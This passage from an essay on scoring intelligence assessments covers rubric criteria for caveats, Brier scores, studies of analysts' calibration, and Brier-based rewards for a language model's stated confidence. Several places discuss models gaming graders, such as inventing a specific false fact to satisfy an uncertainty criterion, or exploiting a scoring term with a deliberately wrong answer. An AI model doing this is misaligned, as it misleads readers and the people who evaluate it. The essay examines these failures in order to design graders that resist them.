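The sentence about Varenia's leaders earns nothing because, with a few words changed, it fits an assessment of a coup: "We have limited insight into the intentions of the army's leaders. If they do not plan a coup, our judgment would change." Analyst B's doubt about the ammunition pier would not fit an assessment of a coup or a harvest.

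At least one of the comparison texts should deal with a similar subject. "We do not know whether the ships are armed" doesn't fit a report on a harvest, but it could appear in almost any report on a fleet. The similar text must not be missing the same evidence, however. If the same cloud covered the ports in both reports, a sound caveat about it could fit both and so fail the test.

The test should cancel only the points for the caveat itself. A stock caveat would then earn the same as no caveat, and an otherwise good assessment would keep its other points. Researchers could check the test by asking experienced analysts to sort a few hundred caveats into useful and empty ones, then comparing the analysts' judgments with the test's results.

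### Experts, new tricks and honest doubt

The three rewritten criteria apply to any subject, so an expert doesn't have to write new ones for each assessment. Applying them can still require expertise. If an analyst names the fleet's unknown commander as the critical gap, only someone who knows Varenia's navy could tell whether the commander matters.

A criterion such as "notes that cloud hid the ammunition pier" would be easy to apply, but someone would have to study the evidence before writing it. Language models can do some of this work, as DR Tulu's search-based criteria and Panasonic's report-specific checks show. The advantage of human-written rubrics is also uncertain. In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, training with human-written rubrics gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 46.4 percent, compared with 39.5 percent for model-written ones, but after correction for length the rates were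 28.0 and 28.2 percent.

A more serious objection is that models will learn to game the new criteria too. A model could write that fog hid the fuel depot when the sky was clear. That false sentence can meet the first criterion and pass the swap test because it is specific. It is worse than a stock caveat, since the minister might send a plane to look at the depot. Specific criteria are therefore safe only if the judge can check the evidence, such as the images and weather records. An invented fact should trigger a veto.

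The penalty should not extend to honest errors of reasoning. One rater in Melbourne complained that a wrong explanation scored lower than no explanation. Under the rewritten criteria, both earn nothing, so an analyst loses no points by attempting an explanation.

The criteria may also penalize honest general doubt. On the first night of a coup, for example, an analyst may know too little to say which missing fact matters most. RubricArmor's experiments show that repairing a rubric can hurt good answers. When a model repaired rubrics for imagined faults, accuracy on one set of difficult conversations fell from 74.7 to 69.1 percent, which was lower than with the unrepaired rubrics.

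A developer could give 1 point out of 3 to a general doubt if the analyst explains why nothing more specific is possible. But that explanation could become a stock phrase too. If a failed attempt at a specific doubt earned nothing, the stock phrase would score better on average for any analyst with less than a one-in-three chance of success.

A human reviewer can make exceptions for cases like the coup. In training, it is probably safer to withhold the point, even though an honest general doubt would go unrewarded in a few drafts, because a stock phrase that earns even one point could spread to every draft.

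## Scoring an assessment by what later happened

Even a repaired rubric grades the text, so writers can still learn what earns points and supply it. The main alternative is to grade the judgment by comparing the probability the analyst gave with what later happened. Adding a remark about incomplete information can't improve that score, because it doesn't change the stated probability or whether Varenia blockades Osk. But this method needs a judgment that events can confirm or contradict, and many hedges don't provide one.

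### Which words allow a score

ODNI's directive gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and assigns the same ranges to both. A scorer who needs a single number could use the midpoints in the last column, which are not in the directive.

| First set | Second set | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 12.5% |
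| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 97% |

Neither set includes "may," "could" or "cannot be ruled out." The sentence "A blockade cannot be ruled out" is true whether the chance is 2 percent or 90 percent. It counts as a warning if a blockade happens, and it isn't wrong if none does, because the writer only called a blockade possible.

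*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) gives a made-up example of a typical forecast. The forecast is that North Korea will quite likely keep making threats, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp turn toward confrontation or conciliation. The writer could claim foresight whether North Korea attacked Seoul, opened up its economy or did nothing new.

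The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers trace such writing to agencies' efforts to avoid blame. Critics attacked US agencies for missing the September 11 plot, then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency that expects criticism for either kind of mistake has good reason to qualify its estimates heavily and avoid claims that anyone could prove wrong. Analysts therefore had a motive to write empty hedges even without a checklist that rewarded such hedges.

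A forecast is clear enough to score if it passes what Tetlock and Mellers call the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future should be able to say whether the event happens without asking what the forecast means. "Varenia is likely preparing to blockade Osk" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a blockade, and whether preparations count if Varenia abandons them. A forecast that would pass is "Varenian warships will probably turn back a merchant ship bound for Osk by June 30."

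### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and the outcome $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an analyst believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $f$. The expected score is

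$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The analyst can't change the first term on the right, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second term is zero when $f = p$ and positive otherwise, so the analyst does best by stating exactly what he or she believes. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an analyst who believed the event was 70 percent likely would expect a worse score for saying so (0.42) than for claiming certainty (0.30).

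The table shows how the average Brier score for events that happen 80 percent of the time depends on what the analyst says about each one.

| Stated probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

When an event is 80 percent likely, an analyst gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected squared-error score by saying 80 percent, which gives 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and exaggerating the probability also scores worse on average than an honest 80 percent.

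A stock caveat has no effect on the score. If a scorer reads "likely" as 67.5 percent, Assessment A scores 0.11 if the blockade happens and 0.46 if it doesn't, and deleting its last three sentences would change neither number. With "cannot be ruled out," the scorer's choice of number would almost entirely determine the score. If no blockade followed, reading the phrase as 5 percent would give 0.0025, and reading it as 50 percent would give 0.25.

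One outcome reveals little about an analyst. An event honestly forecast at 80 percent fails to happen one time in five, and the forecast then scores 0.64, far worse than the blanket hedger's. It takes about 30 unrelated forecasts for the expected gap of 0.09 between their average scores to reach twice its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. A smaller fault, such as saying 75 percent instead of 80, worsens the average score by only 0.0025 and would take about a thousand forecasts to detect.

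Some scholars object to such scoring altogether. *Reading notes on 'Evaluating the Quality of Intelligence Analysis'* (2013) quotes Stephen Marrin's argument that caveats are necessary, and that removing them to measure accuracy also erases the record of the analyst's uncertainty. The objection is fair when forecasts are marked simply right or wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, reply that the Brier score keeps the uncertainty, because "probably" is scored as a probability. Analysts wouldn't need to publish numbers, since a scorer could use the midpoint of the probability range each word stands for.

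### Seven years of Canadian forecasts

The best evidence of how real intelligence forecasts score comes from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for the country's senior officials. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined the reports that 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division produced from March 2005 to December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts attached a number from 0 to 10 to most of their unconditional forecasts, so "very unlikely" might carry a 1, meaning 10 percent. The finished reports omitted the numbers.

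Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. They agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both checked. The table shows what became of all 3,881 judgments in the reports.

| Judgments | Share |
|---|---|
| Explained a past or present event | 25.3% |
| Predicted something only if something else happened | 15.0% |
| Used words such as "could" or "might," too vague for a number | 9.6% |
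| Had an ambiguous outcome | 9.8% |
| Came from a team or lacked other data | 1.2% |
| Received a score | 39.0% |

The 1,514 scored forecasts did very well. Ninety-four percent were on the right side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split that score into three parts:

$$B = \text{variance} - \text{discrimination} + \text{calibration error}$$

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

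The variance, 0.240, is the score the analysts would have received if they had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Discrimination measures how well they separated events that happened from those that did not, and it removed about three-quarters of the variance. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from how often the events happened.

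The remaining error came mainly from underconfidence, meaning that the analysts' probabilities were too close to 50 percent. Changing every 75 percent to 90, every 25 percent to 10, and the other values similarly would have reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those more important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that a professional norm of caution caused the underconfidence.

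Despite this caution, the analysts seldom chose probabilities between 40 and 60 percent, where forecasters who only wanted to be safe would have stayed. But they could also hedge by writing "could" or "might," and those forecasts never received a number. When Mandel and Barnes treated such words as 50 percent, the average score rose only to 0.097. Even so, the main analysis excluded about a third of the unconditional forecasts because their wording was too vague or their outcomes were too unclear.

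### Officials who should have hedged more

Many national security officials have the opposite problem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Participants estimated the chances that statements were true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time.

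Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25, which is what they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to every question. Hedging every answer this way scores worse than well-calibrated judgment but better than serious overconfidence.

Some of the officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. They scored 0.274 on average, which was better than the 0.291 averaged by the other officials but still worse than they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

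Friedman collected quick personal answers on many subjects, while the Canadian forecasts came from specialists and were reviewed by managers and often colleagues. Together the two studies show that general advice about hedging is risky, because telling everyone to express more doubt would have helped most of Friedman's officials but made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* similarly warns that instructions to beware of overconfidence may produce underconfidence and less informative assessments. An agency has to score its own forecasts to know whether they should express more doubt or less.

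### Process or accuracy

ODNI's reviews hold analysts accountable for their process, meaning how they describe sources, weigh alternatives and explain doubts. Even the accuracy grade reflects only how clearly analysts state a judgment. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the arguments for this approach and for judging analysts by results.

The strongest argument for judging analysts by their process is fairness, because world politics is partly unpredictable and a careful analyst can be unlucky. Analysts who fear punishment for bad luck may copy the consensus, believing they can't all be fired, or insist that a failed forecast was just early. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports a related worry among scholars that being held responsible for results makes people too anxious to perform well.

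People can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only when earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Intelligence agency managers might likewise add easy forecasts or reclassify errors as "almost right."

Those who favor judging results answer that process standards can turn into ritual, with analysts working to look rigorous, for example by adding a stock caveat. Scoring accuracy could also protect a dissenter whom colleagues consider careless but who keeps being right, and it leaves analysts free to use methods that no standard mentions. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that luck matters less as the number of forecasts grows. Forecasting ability also seems to persist. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*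 (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) describes a tournament with 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, in which individual skill was surprisingly consistent over two years.

The workload is a weaker objection. An intelligence official estimated that checking nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean going through at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by each checking one judgment a day. It would take five people if they had weekends off. Reluctance may be the larger obstacle. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the US agencies resist measuring accuracy and prefer critical review.

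The choice between process and accuracy also depends on whether analysts who follow the standards make better judgments, which an agency could test. In their article on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers call the assumption that they do a "massive institutional bet." Agencies already have the grades. If they also scored the forecasts, they could see whether highly graded analysts were later more accurate. That would test the third assumption that Marcoci and colleagues identified behind ICD 203, which their experiments left open. Ideally, the comparison would use separate grades for each standard. If analysts with high marks for expressing uncertainty did not forecast better, reviewers might be rewarding empty caveats.

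### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can use the same arithmetic as a reward for a language model. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the model no reason to express doubt, because a confident guess earns as much as a guess that the model labels as one. To change this, the developer has the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracts a Brier term:

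$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60 percent chance, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60 percent and 0.20 if it states 100 percent.

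The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. With both terms, that strategy scores zero, which is less than the expected score of any honest attempt with some chance of being correct. Adding a stock caveat doesn't raise the score because it changes neither the answer nor the stated confidence.

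Scoring against the outcome works for a short answer with one probability, but an assessment should also help its reader think about related questions. A developer could therefore have a reader use the model's assessment to estimate the chances of several events, then base the model's reward on the reader's Brier score. The reader could be a person or, more cheaply, another language model.

In the Varenian case, suppose the cloud clears and a new image shows that the ships took on no ammunition. A reader of Assessment A might still put the chance of a blockade at 65 percent, because the text doesn't explain why the pier matters. A reader of Assessment B might lower it to 15 percent. If no blockade follows, the first reader scores 0.42 and the second 0.02. These numbers are invented, and a naval expert would not need Analyst B's help interpreting the image. But the example shows how an outcome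 score could reward a specific doubt but not a stock caveat.

The model writing the assessment must not know the questions in advance, or it could list a probability for each and leave out the reasons. The reader must not know the outcomes. This is hard to ensure when developers train on past events, because language models may already have read about them. Invented intelligence problems, like those in the Melbourne experiment, avoid this difficulty, and their answers are available immediately.

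### Do models' uncertainty words track their confidence?

A scorer can turn a model's "likely" into a number only if the model uses the word consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. The test did not require models to use words as people do, so a model could use "perhaps" for answers it was nearly sure of, as long as it always did so.

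To measure confidence, they had each model answer the same question several more times. If one in ten of the new answers contradicted a sentence in the original answer, they put the model's confidence in that sentence at 90 percent. They then averaged the model's confidence in all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think," to get that phrase's value for the model on that set of questions.

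The table shows results for five of the models. The first two columns give the average gap, in percentage points, between a phrase's value and the model's confidence in new sentences containing the phrase. The last two show how well the ranking of phrases on one set of questions matched the ranking on another, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Model | Gap, same set of questions | Gap, different set | Ranking match, with unhedged sentences | Ranking match, hedges only |
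|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 | 21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 | 13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, the rankings agreed far less once Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. The models distinguished fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging, but much less so between one hedge and another.

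Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest models in the study, had a gap of only 12 points across different sets of questions. But the values of its phrases also had a spread of only about 8 percent of their average, so the small gap may show only that the model used nearly all of its hedges at about the same level of confidence. That is hardly more useful than a large gap to a reader who relies on the difference between "likely" and "very likely."

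A model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as confident under this measure, so the test compares hedges with a model's consistency rather than its accuracy. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, an agency would be unwise to assume that a model's "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. It would be safer to have the model give a probability, score that probability against outcomes, and have a program insert the matching word from the directive.

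### Outcomes that come late, never come or change

An analyst may need to know in April whether a forecast for December was well judged, but until December only its text can be graded. Some outcomes never become clear, and a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met. Deadlines can also be arbitrary. Tetlock and Mellers ask whether an expert deserves to be called wrong for predicting in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years but not within five. It collapsed in three, but the expert was much closer to the truth than most colleagues.

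A good warning may also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a blockade at 90 percent, the minister recalls the sailors, and Varenia responds by ordering its fleet home. The analyst's forecast scores 0.81, which is worse than the 0.01 for a colleague who said 10 percent. The analyst could instead forecast what Varenia would do if the minister did nothing, but nobody can check that forecast once the minister acts.

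One partial remedy is to score the assessment on earlier events that the warning is less likely to change, such as whether the ships have loaded ammunition. That would reward Analyst B for naming the pier and giving a probability.

The Brier score penalizes missed attacks and false alarms equally, though some analysts defend exaggerated warnings because missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that policymakers could choose scores that weight the two errors differently, but a crude version would destroy the incentive for honesty. If the score penalized a missed attack three times as heavily as a false alarm, an analyst who believed the chance of an attack was 30 percent would get the best expected score by stating 56 percent. The minister would then receive a distorted probability and might add another margin for safety. It is better for the analyst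 to report 30 percent and for the minister to decide whether that is enough to act on.

### Easy questions

A proper scoring rule rewards honest answers to a given set of questions, but it doesn't stop analysts from choosing easy ones. In Phoenix, Arizona, a forecaster can score very well in summer by predicting no rain every day. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a coin toss with drawing a card. The best forecast for heads is 50 percent, which scores 0.25. The best forecast for drawing an ace from a shuffled deck is 1 in 13, which scores about 0.07 on average. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster does much better without being more skilled.

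An analyst whose 50 useful forecasts have an average score of 0.16 could exploit this by adding 50 predictions that are 99 percent certain, such as that a stable government will survive the week. The average would fall to about 0.085, but the minister would have 50 more sentences to read. Like padding a text with caveats, this earns credit for something the reader doesn't need.

The Canadian scores could also partly reflect easy questions. A variance of 0.240 means only that the events were split fairly evenly between happening and not happening, which could be true even if the outcomes were easy to predict. To check this, Mandel and Barnes had experts sort the forecasts by difficulty. On a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the analysts scored 0.966 on the easier forecasts and 0.913 on the harder ones, so easy questions can't explain most of their success.

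The simplest protection is to let someone other than the analyst choose the questions. If the minister's office picks them and several analysts answer the same ones, no analyst gains an advantage from easier questions. For ordinary reports, Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that independent raters could judge in advance how predictable each event is, so that scorers can allow for difficulty.

### Reasons that a forecast score can't grade

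Assessments A and B both call a blockade "likely," so their Brier scores will be identical whatever Varenia does. Scoring the forecast removes the 0.2-point advantage that the four-item rubric gave Assessment A, but it gives Analyst B no credit for the evidence, the doubt about the ammunition or the alternative explanation. The minister needs all three before the outcome is known. Scoring readers' forecasts could measure some of the value of this information, but only where someone can turn it into a question with a clear answer.

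An accurate forecast can also rest on bad reasoning. If the blockade happens because of a mutiny that neither analyst foresaw, both receive the same good score. A quarter of the Canadian judgments explained events instead of predicting them. Later evidence sometimes shows whether such judgments were right, as inspections did for Iraq's weapons, but often it doesn't.

The Cipher Brief's article on the intelligence cycle proposes a searchable log, which could also link analysts' reasons to results. Analysts would record the weight they gave each source and could not revise an entry later, so when a forecast failed, reviewers could look for the assumption responsible. The article comes from people who are building such a system, and it acknowledges that they have yet to demonstrate it over a long track record.

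Agencies could also combine the two kinds of grading. Tetlock and Mellers point to banks that limit the risks traders may take and reward profits made within those limits. A trader who makes a fortune by breaking the rules can still be fired. Similarly, an intelligence agency might count forecasts toward an analyst's record only if the assessment met a few specific criteria, such as the rewritten one on uncertainty. Reviewers would need to include every qualifying forecast so that nobody could leave out the failures. Assessment A would not qualify. Assessment B would, but it could not be scored until the outcome was known.
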